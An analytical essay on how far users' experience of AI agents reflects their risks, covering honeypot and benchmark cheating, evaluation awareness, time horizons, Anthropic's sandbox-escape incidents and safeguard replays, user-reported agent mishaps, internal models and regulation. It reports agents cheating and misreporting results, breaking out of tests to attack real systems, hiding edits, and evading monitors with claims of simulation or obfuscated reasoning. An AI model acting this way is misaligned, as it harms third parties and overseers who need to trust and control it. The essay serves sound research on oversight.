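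Astra left the honeypot alone, but it is less clear how far that improvement carries over to other situations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put Astra in simulated security exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra broke the rules by going outside the exercise and doing things such as submitting malicious code to a public software project. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the setting might be simulated, and the institute doesn't know how much that affected its actions.

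### The same models on ordinary work

Agents misbehave far less often on everyday tasks. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra and had a monitor look for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. The monitor flagged 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%). Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* quotes an earlier, higher estimate of about 1 in 400 from GPT-5.6 Sol's system card.

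GPT-5.6 Sol's honeypot rate of 55.4% is about 400 times its rate of 0.135% on ordinary tasks. Difficulty can't explain all of the gap, because the honeypot test also included a deliberate temptation, had no safeguards and counted a different kind of behaviour. Researchers could isolate the effect of difficulty by placing the same honeypot beside easy problems too. Even so, an OpenAI employee who used GPT-5.6 Sol for a hundred coding tasks would probably have seen nothing seriously wrong, and would have had little reason to expect what it did on the security problems.

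Less serious misbehaviour was much more common on ordinary work. The monitor flagged minor problems, often overstated confidence or success, in 19.46% of GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks and 13.62% of Astra's. Greenblatt complained about these same problems, and users who checked could learn something from them.

In November 2026, a researcher who posts as peralice reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on a set of honeypot tests, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. In one test where Fable 5.2 cheated unusually often, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the test measured agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%.

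This suggests that some of Fable 5.2's good behaviour depends on whether it appears to be in a test, although peralice did the work in a few days and calls it tentative. Some of its cheating was also easy to miss. Fable 5.2's account of its solution was so plausible that peralice at first thought the grader had made a mistake, but the numbers in the code were different from the ones it reported.

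Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 point to a similar problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts showed signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. Anthropic didn't report whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. Low cheating rates in tests are therefore weaker evidence than they used to be, but a model that recognises a test isn't necessarily hiding something.

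### What a time horizon measures

Impossible tasks are an extreme case. To see how success declines as tasks get longer, METR estimates each model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then give the tasks to an agent and fit a curve to its successes and failures. The curve is logistic, which means that it slopes smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. If h is the 50% time horizon and t is the length of a task, the chance of success is

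p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

where β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, p is 50% whatever the slope.

Since t is the human expert's time, an agent with a horizon of ten hours might itself work for much less than that.

In June 2026, METR (2026) put the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11.3 hours. With β set to 1 for illustration, the model would succeed at 98% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes, 92% of one-hour tasks and 22% of 40-hour tasks. A user who sets only short tasks would find it almost perfectly reliable.

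The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours, partly because the test set has few long tasks. When METR (2026) updated the set in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks were eight hours or longer. METR had timed people on just 5 of those and estimated the times for the rest.

Cheating is a second source of uncertainty. METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting those attempts as successes would raise the estimate to more than 270 hours. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about tests it wasn't supposed to see. METR thinks the wording of the instructions and the prompts in the scaffold can affect how often a model cheats.

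METR's time horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time, so it doesn't measure how the agent fails. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks at their time horizon and solve 50. The first reports all 50 failures, while the second admits to 20 and fakes results for the other 30. METR would give them the same time horizon, but anyone who relied on the second agent's work would have 30 false results.

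The user might even prefer the agent that cheats, since it appears to succeed 80% of the time. METR's researchers can inspect each run for cheating, but even their graders miss some of it at first. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs originally scored as successes to be illegitimate. A user who accepts a day's worth of work after a quick look is in a worse position to catch cheating than the automatic grader.

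### How risk adds up over a long run

Longer tasks are riskier even if every step is as safe as in a short session. If each step independently carries a 0.1% risk of a serious failure, the chance of at least one such failure in n steps is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Steps in the run | Chance of at least one serious failure |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | 5% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

A typical Claude Code session has around 40 actions, which is close to the first row. To keep the risk of a 5,000-step run down to 5%, the agent would need a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 per step, roughly a hundred times lower. An agent can therefore seem safe enough in a short session but be far too risky to leave running for days.

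If every step carries the same risk, a user's experience with short sessions also limits how risky long runs can be. A thousand 50-step sessions without a serious failure make 50,000 clean steps. By the rule of three, the risk per step is then at most about 3 in 50,000, and the chance of a serious failure in a 5,000-step run is at most about 26%. That is far from safe, but it is a useful limit.

The limit holds only if a step in a long run is like a step in a short session, and often it isn't. The risk probably rises when an agent has already failed several times, as in the UK AI Security Institute's exercises, and a short session usually ends, or the user steps in, before that point. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.6 tended to stop early after processing 500,000 to 700,000 tokens (the word fragments models read and write). Someone who starts a new session for every small job would never see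 what happens that late.

The steps aren't independent either, and this can make the formula overestimate the chance of a serious failure. Suppose the agent is given a task it can't do in one run out of ten, and that those runs carry a 1% risk per step while the others carry none. The average risk is still 0.1% per step, so the formula predicts that 99% of runs will have had a serious failure after 5,000 steps. In fact only about 10% will, because the failures are concentrated in those runs, at about 50 each. Someone who knew only the average risk per step couldn't tell which kind of run they were about to start.

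One failure may also lead to another. In Greenblatt's projects, agents that took over earlier work often believed the misleading reports left with it and continued from there. Greenblatt found that agents were more likely to cheat as more agent labour went into a task, though larger tasks may simply give them more reasons to cheat.

However, the formula ignores that a long run also gives an agent time to find and fix its mistakes. Greenblatt used separate agents to review the work. Together with specially written instructions, this solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another. But the reviewers seemed to judge a project less well when the agents had used regular reviews to decide what to do next. Greenblatt suspects that the work had become better at passing reviews than at meeting its goal, much as training can favour results that only look good to the grader.

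## What the product around the model changes

Greenblatt's reviewing agents improved the finished work without changing the model that did it. Vendors usually also shape an agent's behaviour with standing instructions, a check before risky actions, restrictions on the agent's tools, filters against misuse, and limits on time and spending. When these work, the user sees a well-behaved agent and may credit the model with restraint that came from the product.

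The obvious way to separate the model's effect from the product's is to run the same model with and without each layer. Few users would do this, but Anthropic did something similar in 2026, after its models broke into other organisations' computers during tests that left out several of the usual layers.

### Four break-ins during security tests

Anthropic published its assessment of the four incidents in September 2026. In each incident, a Claude model was doing an exercise that required it to break into a practice machine and retrieve a flag. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The instructions did not list the systems it was allowed to attack. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the misuse filters that Anthropic adds to its released products. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

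Anthropic is most worried about an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that deliberately scan new packages. One of the machines leaked its login details, and the model used these to get into a company's live database.

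Throughout the run, Mythos 5 mostly described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the model, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real only three times, or after about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

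Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the flag on its practice target, so it searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name. It downloaded the company's user records and deleted an account. In its reasoning, it recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

An unreleased research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down after 24 hours. It searched for the machine and broke into an unrelated system, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name. Stopping may have been luck, because the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of Anthropic's replays from that point.

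The fourth model, an early version of Opus 4.6, accidentally cut itself off from its target. It tried to quit, but the quit command didn't work, and it went on to break into another organisation's machine. It tried to quit seven more times during the run.

### What each layer contributes

Anthropic replayed parts of these runs with small changes, which shows fairly directly how instructions affect the model's behavior. In unaltered replays, Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company about 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A banner on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and a firm note in the user's turn reduced it to zero. So if a programmer's agent has never acted outside its project, the model may be cautious, or the programmer may have told it where the project ends.

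The timing of an instruction also matters. In replays that started in the middle of an attack, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own work came in between, and in 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder it never stopped. People who use Claude Code send new prompts often, so the agent has usually read an instruction fairly recently. They might well see less obedience from the same model if they left it alone for a day, although instructions may lose their effect more slowly in a run that is going well than in these replays.

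An interactive product also lets the agent stop easily by handing the problem back to the user. The research model had no such option. When Anthropic changed the model's instructions to let it quit without penalty if the environment had failed, it quit every time within four turns of losing its target. To a user, an agent that stops to ask for help looks modest about its abilities, but the same model might keep going if nobody was there to ask.

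A product can also restrict an agent's tools. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. An agent without network access can't break into anyone's database, and using it many times would not reveal whether it would try.

Anthropic also tested whether its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. The safeguards were auto mode, misuse filters that block dangerous hacking requests, and a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards, mainly for signs of sabotage.

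| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse filters | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Auto mode | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 7% of actions | Would have denied 55% of actions |
| Later review | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged the incident | Flagged about 50% of the attack |

The filters would have ended each session almost immediately because the instructions openly described an attack. They also flagged more than 40% of turns when Anthropic scored the actions alone. A user who gets a refusal from such a filter may attribute it to the model's good character, even though a separate program blocked the request and the model might have complied.

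Auto mode did badly on the research model, perhaps because that run looked like a normal exercise, which auto mode is instructed to allow. After three denials in a row, it prompts the user, which Anthropic expects would alert them. This is less reassuring because users approve almost every permission prompt. The later review missed Mythos 5 because the model's claims about a simulation persuaded the monitor too. With the model's reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

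Limits on time and tokens can make an agent look restrained. Mythos 5 was preparing a second malicious package when its session timed out, and the Opus 4.6 run ended only because the model had used up its token allowance.

### Could it happen in ordinary use?

Anthropic thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and says the filters and auto mode in its released products give further protection. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it has also published much that makes Claude look bad, including a correction of its first account. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because of the models' repeated statements that they were in a simulation. By September it thought it had relied too much on those statements. It has signed an agreement giving METR wide access to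 transcripts and staff for an independent investigation.

There are good reasons to believe the claim. In the exercises, the models had instructions to attack something, but they couldn't reach the target or find the flag. They stuck to the assigned task and didn't try to hide what they were doing. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. But the kinds of transcript it lists come from its own testing and training, so the search is weak evidence about what happens to customers.

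The best evidence against the claim comes from Anthropic's own follow-up tests. The tests simulated work in software engineering, data engineering and the running of computer systems, and gave models tasks they couldn't finish without probing or crossing the boundary of their sandbox, the closed-off environment they were working in. Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59% and Opus 4.6 in 56%. Anthropic concludes that the behaviour is not unique to hacking exercises. Newer models tried much less often, with Opus 5 doing so in 15% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

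Those percentages can't be applied to everyday programming, because every task in the test was impossible within the rules. Programmers sometimes set such tasks by accident, for instance when an agent lacks a permission it needs, but nobody has published how often. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the conditions in a similar test, based on the hacking exercises, arise in real use.

The claim is therefore plausible for conduct as severe as the four incidents, but much weaker for smaller trespasses. Part of the argument also depends on Anthropic's safeguards, which don't carry over when someone runs the model through other software.

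### How far a scaffold changes ability

An agent's surroundings might change its capabilities as well as its conduct. Many programmers expect a polished product to get far more out of a model than a researcher's test setup would. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique of METR's time horizons, complained that METR doesn't test Claude Code or Codex. METR replied in the comments that it had tested both.

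METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares these products with the two scaffolds METR normally uses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is little more than the basic agent loop. Triframe has several copies of the model propose actions and several more rate them, then carries out the highest-rated action. Claude Code and Codex have much more elaborate instructions, and each developer has tuned its product for its own models.

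METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. It then recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the results (a bootstrap) and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of resamples, close to the 50% expected if the two were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it may have done worse, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

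The comparison was rough in places. METR worried that it had given Claude Code too few tokens, so it raised the limit from 8 million to 32 million, and the result barely changed. It thinks extra instructions not to give up early might have helped both products moderately. It also ran Codex with plain GPT-5. A version trained for Codex might have done better, though METR doubts it would more than double the time horizon. METR's earlier tests with other models had found no major improvement either.

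Older research found much larger effects. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo repair real software faults. It fixed 11% of them with an ordinary command line and 18% with search and editing tools designed for a language model, so changing only the scaffold increased the number of repairs by almost two-thirds.

Both results can be right. GPT-4 Turbo was poor at using a computer, so simpler tools could help it a lot. Developers have since trained models heavily on this kind of work, and a recent model may need less help. The studies also made different comparisons, since METR's basic scaffold already gave the model workable tools. METR also notes that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, whereas its tests leave the agent to work alone. A product could be much more pleasant to work with and do no better in such a test.

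Some of the behaviour METR saw makes sense only with a user present. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do something more "if you want", although nobody was there to answer. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, discovered at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Claude Code's instructions call for to-do lists on long tasks, and METR suspects that the model avoids unticking completed items. Someone who saw only the finished work could not tell how much of this behaviour came from the model and how much from the instructions.

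The choice between these scaffolds made little difference to the ability of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, but instructions and permissions greatly changed what Claude did in Anthropic's replays. The models and tests differed, so the contrast is only suggestive. If it holds more widely, users can learn a fair amount about a model's capability from a consumer product, but the model's good conduct there is a poor guide to its conduct elsewhere.

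### Developers fix what users notice

Developers also change their products in response to user complaints. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in every thousand sessions, and users notice 80 of them. The developer fixes 60 of the noticed mistakes and none of the others. Users now see 20 mistakes instead of 80 and correctly conclude that the agent is much better. But the 20 unnoticed mistakes remain, and they now make up half the total instead of a fifth.

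These numbers are invented, but Anthropic describes a real choice of this kind. It trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first practised on tasks that Anthropic had deliberately made impossible, and training rewarded it only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. The second version's training left out these tasks and also penalised unnecessary questions. Anthropic's employees found the second version much more usable, and the company released it. Alignment tests had shown a slight decline in that version, but no more than the usual variation between training runs.

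Anthropic now says it was a mistake to leave out those tasks. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of them averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The employees' preference was reasonable on the evidence they had. Needless questions annoy people every day, but few people regularly give an agent an impossible task and check how it coped.

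An accident at Google shows how training can remove the visible sign of a problem and leave the problem in place. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the terms the model used when openly discussing shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Features of its solutions associated with shortcuts also became 26% more common.

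If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen a big improvement.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from whatever set the penalty. The model in that run kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The experiment was small and not part of any released model, so it doesn't show that Gemini hides its shortcuts. Google cites it as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

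By 2025, OpenAI's paper *CoT Monitoring* had similarly reported, as an anecdote, that agents found more complex and less detectable ways to cheat as the company scaled up training. But developers also run their own tests for faults that users can't see and so can't complain about. The fall in sandbox crossings from 59% for Mythos 5 to zero for Mythos 5.1 suggests that developers can reduce such faults once they know what to look for.

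### When users widen the permissions

Users can remove some of these layers by giving an agent more access, and several have been unpleasantly surprised. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted the app's live database. Lemkin had told it to change nothing without permission and expected it to comply. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored. Lemkin initially believed this, but he then tried to restore the data and succeeded. In response, Replit changed the product to separate test data from live data automatically.

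Several of the best-known cases of 2026 involve OpenClaw, a free assistant that people install on their own computers. Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* explains that the assistant remembers earlier work, takes instructions through a messaging app, and then operates the computer by itself.

Chris Boyd, a software engineer, first had OpenClaw email him a news summary every morning. He then gave it access to iMessage, presumably expecting it to be about as dependable. It sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). A faulty news summary would have affected only Boyd, but once OpenClaw had access to iMessage, a fault could reach everyone in his contacts.

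Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports that in August 2026 an Australian identified only as Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, gave OpenClaw the chore of booking gym classes. The agent found a way to book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew later asked whether there was a way to move up a waiting list, which most people would take as a question. The agent discovered that the booking system let any user cancel anyone else's reservation, and successfully tried this on the person at the top of the list.

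Andrew asked the agent to put the person back, but it couldn't. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government security agency, described the removal as an unintended way of doing what the user had asked, and one the user had not explicitly approved. The details come mainly from Andrew's account to ABC News.

According to Willison (2026), OpenClaw was running Opus 4.6, a model that many programmers were using for everyday coding. Nobody had told it to attack anything, so the case counts against Anthropic's claim about ordinary use, but only slightly, because the harm was limited to one person's place on a waiting list and OpenClaw does not include Claude Code's auto mode.

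Mainstream products also surprise their users. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, warned people about using AI for mundane tasks after he asked Claude to renumber some pages and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes the agent blaming its own "carelessness". This looks like a lack of ability, whereas the gym agent carried out its plan competently. Baude recovered the files from Dropbox, a storage service that keeps copies. Without it, he would have lost a year of notes to the same mistake by the same model.

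Some of these accidents happen too fast for a person to prevent. Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026) reports that an agent in the code editor Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a similar allegation about Claude Code. A user can interrupt an agent that is slowly heading in the wrong direction, but preventing a nine-second deletion requires a check that runs before the command.

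## Models that the public has not used

AI companies run some models that nobody outside the company can use. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) predicted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems would first be used inside the companies that develop them, and that a growing number might never be released.

### What a developer runs internally

An internal model is often newer than the one on sale. Staff use it for weeks or months while the company tests it and prepares the release. Customers know only the older model, and the last improvement can be a poor guide to the next one. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, and the company judged it to be a bigger jump in capability than most of its earlier releases.

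An internal model may also be larger than the public ones, because a model that is too expensive to offer to millions of customers could still be worth running for a few hundred researchers. Customers who learn which mistakes a smaller model makes still can't tell which of them a larger one would make.

Companies also keep versions that lack the released model's safety training and other safeguards. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that developers often use these "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, because they are more valuable for research. Someone who has seen Claude refuse to write malicious software can't infer that a helpful-only version would also refuse, and it would probably comply. That is a risk of misuse rather than misalignment, but Kwon and Casper point out that an employee could also accidentally steer an internal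 system toward a harmful goal with a badly written prompt.

Some internal models are unfinished. Developers save copies, called snapshots, during training, and staff may start using one while training continues. Customers get the finished model, so they never see any behaviour that later training removed.

### The early versions of Mythos Preview

Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, so Anthropic kept the first usable version out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours of tests, which it had not done before. A team ran about a dozen quick assessments, which included replaying a week of real staff requests and having security specialists try to get the model to steal its own weights. The team found no sign of a coherent harmful goal, and Anthropic opened the model to its staff on 24 February.

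The worst behaviour appeared only after that. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a sandbox and message the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method, unprompted, on several obscure but public websites. Another time, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, and it shut down all similar evaluations for every user, despite warnings to be careful. In a third case, it found a way to edit files without permission and kept the changes out of the files' recorded history. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions.

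Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. In every test that isolated propensity, all the versions in use looked safer than the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the extra risk to greater capability and the new uses it made possible. If risk is the product of propensity to misbehave, capability and opportunity, it doubles when propensity halves and the other two double. A customer who correctly noticed Claude behaving better with each release could therefore still have misjudged the risk.

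Many Anthropic employees may not have noticed anything either. The early versions tried to conceal a forbidden action in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions, and Anthropic's automatic monitoring found clear cases in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. At those rates, Anthropic's advantage over its customers comes more from its records than from its staff's impressions.

### How far behind the public is

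The known delays range from weeks to months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) puts the time between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement at six weeks or more. The delay for the finished model was shorter, because Anthropic was still adjusting the training after 24 February. Most of the public waited longer, because Anthropic at first gave the model only to a small number of partners for cyber defence. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems, and criminals could have used it to do the same.

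Acharya and Delaney give an example in *The Hidden AI Frontier*. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model that could perform at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, which it did not plan to release for months. People could not find out how good OpenAI's AI was at mathematics by trying GPT-5.

Outsiders know about these delays because the companies announced the models. A model that a company uses for a year and never mentions doesn't appear in any estimate, so the known cases could make the typical delay look shorter than it is.

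But companies have a strong commercial reason to keep the gap small, because a company that kept a clearly better model to itself would risk losing customers to its rivals. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 in early September, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Competition is also close. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on an index of AI capabilities, and that Google was closer to the lead than it had been since February.

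Internal models may also be worse at everyday work than outsiders imagine. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally with time horizons estimated from the models' benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. This comparison doesn't measure the gap between internal and public models, because research inside a company is messier than a benchmark, but it casts doubt on the idea that staff already have agents that reliably finish months of work unaided.

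The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap between companies' internal and public models to grow. A public release takes a lot of work that doesn't help a company build its next model, such as filters against misuse, user interfaces, legal review, and training for tasks like designing slides. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) argues that as AI takes over more of AI research, the time spent on this work will set a company back further, while revenue from current models will matter less than reaching superintelligence first. Stix and colleagues had also expected companies to cut back on releases for competitive gain. Both predictions are based on companies' incentives, and the releases of 2026 fit them only partly. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, but OpenAI released a new family of models every two or three months.

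Patel also points out that a fixed delay matters more when progress is faster. If some measure of capability doubles every six months, a model three months ahead scores about 1.4 times as high. If it doubles every three months, the same delay makes the score twice as high. An outsider would therefore need to know both when staff began using a model and how fast the company was progressing to work out the gap in capability.

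### What employees told Axios

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer think it is safe to release their companies' strongest internal models. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates.

The sources said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They described models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

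OpenAI replied that it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may slow down or hold back even when this is costly. It also said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow for more security. Neither reply, as Mills quotes it, disputes what the sources said about the models.

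This is reported opinion, and the sources are anonymous. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Two dozen sources are too few to show which, since more than 1,300 people at Anthropic alone answered its August poll. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist.

The public has seen much better evidence that the internal models are powerful than that they are out of control. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other mathematical results. Other people can check a proof, so they can confirm this ability without relying on the companies' claims.

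There is less evidence about control. Unreleased models took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic has published the incidents with Mythos Preview. But Mills gives no failure rates for the containment tests that the sources mention. One proof is enough to show what a model can do, but estimating how often it misbehaves takes more than one alarming transcript.

A company may also hold back a model for reasons unrelated to whether it can control the model. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what attackers could do with it, and a perfectly obedient model would have raised the same concern. News that a model is "too dangerous to release" is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model is misaligned.

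### Free, older and cheaper models

Many people haven't used the best public models either. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy thinks people who judge AI by outdated models and people who use the latest ones for professional work are talking past each other.

Figures on how many people use the strongest public models are mostly indirect. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman) reports that the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, so about four in five used it less often or not at all. The 19% is an upper limit on near-daily use of the strongest public models, since it includes people who use weaker ones.

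OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) implies that at least 60% of business customers' requests in April went to models other than frontier ones, though these customers might be expected to use the best models available. Newsroom America reports the paper's finding that between 20 April and 22 November, weekly requests per user rose 3.5-fold for frontier models and 1.4-fold for all models together. The share of requests that went to frontier models therefore grew 2.5-fold. Since that share can't exceed 100%, it was at most 40% in April and may have been much lower.

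Experience with agents is uneven too. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that almost everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, while use is less common outside the company, even though the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Free accounts also limit what people see an agent do. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), free users could have three active scheduled tasks, each running no more than once a day. Plus and Pro subscribers, unlike free users, could also have ChatGPT act whenever a new email arrived.

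People who use models that anyone can download are further behind, at least on cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart report that the best of these models scores about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models did six or seven months earlier. If developers have models at least six weeks ahead of their products, someone who judges AI's hacking ability by a downloadable model is about eight months out of date.

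All this makes agents look less capable than they are, which encourages people to dismiss the risk because their own agent is incompetent. Anyone who can afford a subscription can correct this impression now by trying a much stronger agent, but they still won't have access to a developer's internal models.

### What outsiders can check

A sceptic might object that outsiders can't check this argument if only insiders have the evidence. Insiders also have interests of their own, since a reputation for having a model too powerful to release could help a company attract investors and staff. A company without such a model could still claim to have one.

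The objection is a good reason not to take anyone's word that a particular secret model is dangerous. But it doesn't show that the secret model is like the public one, because outsiders can't check that either. Interests also conflict, since employees who oppose a release are arguing against something that would earn their company money. And an unreleased model may behave better than its predecessor, as the final Mythos Preview did on most of Anthropic's tests.

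Outsiders also have some evidence, and the most detailed is in system cards. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without putting the model on general sale. In the card, Anthropic describes embarrassing incidents and admits that the 24-hour review missed the worst behaviour. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the introduction of that review an important and overlooked detail. But Anthropic decided what to include, published the card weeks after staff began using the model, and reported mostly on tests of the final version.

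Outside evaluators provide a partial check on the company's account. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several groups, including government organisations, to test for risks such as hacking and loss of control. When an outside test began with the model apparently already sabotaging its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage. But evaluators depend on the developer for access and can't test a model they haven't heard of.

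Laws could in principle apply to a model that its developer never announces. Kwon and Casper examined four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026.

| Rules | What they require for internal models | What they leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Confidential risk summaries every quarter, incident reports within 15 days, protection for some whistleblowers | A definition of "extensive" internal use, and any way to verify the summaries |
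| New York's RAISE Act | Confidential risk summaries every quarter, incident reports within 72 hours, registration of developers | The same two things, and protection for whistleblowers |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A general description of how the company manages risk, reports of serious incidents | Detailed reports on models that never go on the market |
| AIREA, a bill in the US Congress | Code, training data and model weights on request | Enforcement against models that never leave the company |

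Kwon and Casper see three weaknesses in these rules. First, it is often unclear whether internal use counts, especially when a company can describe it as research. Second, regulators can't request information about a model they don't know exists. Third, internal models can change between assessments. A company might assess a system in January, then spend February training it further and connecting it to new tools. If the company considers each change too small to report, regulators may not know by March that the system has changed substantially.

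Maheshwari and colleagues read the Californian, New York and European rules as already requiring reports on the risks of internal use. They propose a common format, with a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, which would help with the timing problem. But the quarterly summaries under the two state laws are confidential, so regulators could learn much more without the public learning much.

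To close the gap, Patel would legally bar a company from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to that model for at least 90 days. Patel argues that if a company's safeguards are too weak for a public release, letting the model develop the next one is even more dangerous than releasing it. This argument is persuasive for a model that evades its monitors, but less so for one like Mythos Preview, because the partners and employees who had access were much less likely than strangers to use it for crime.

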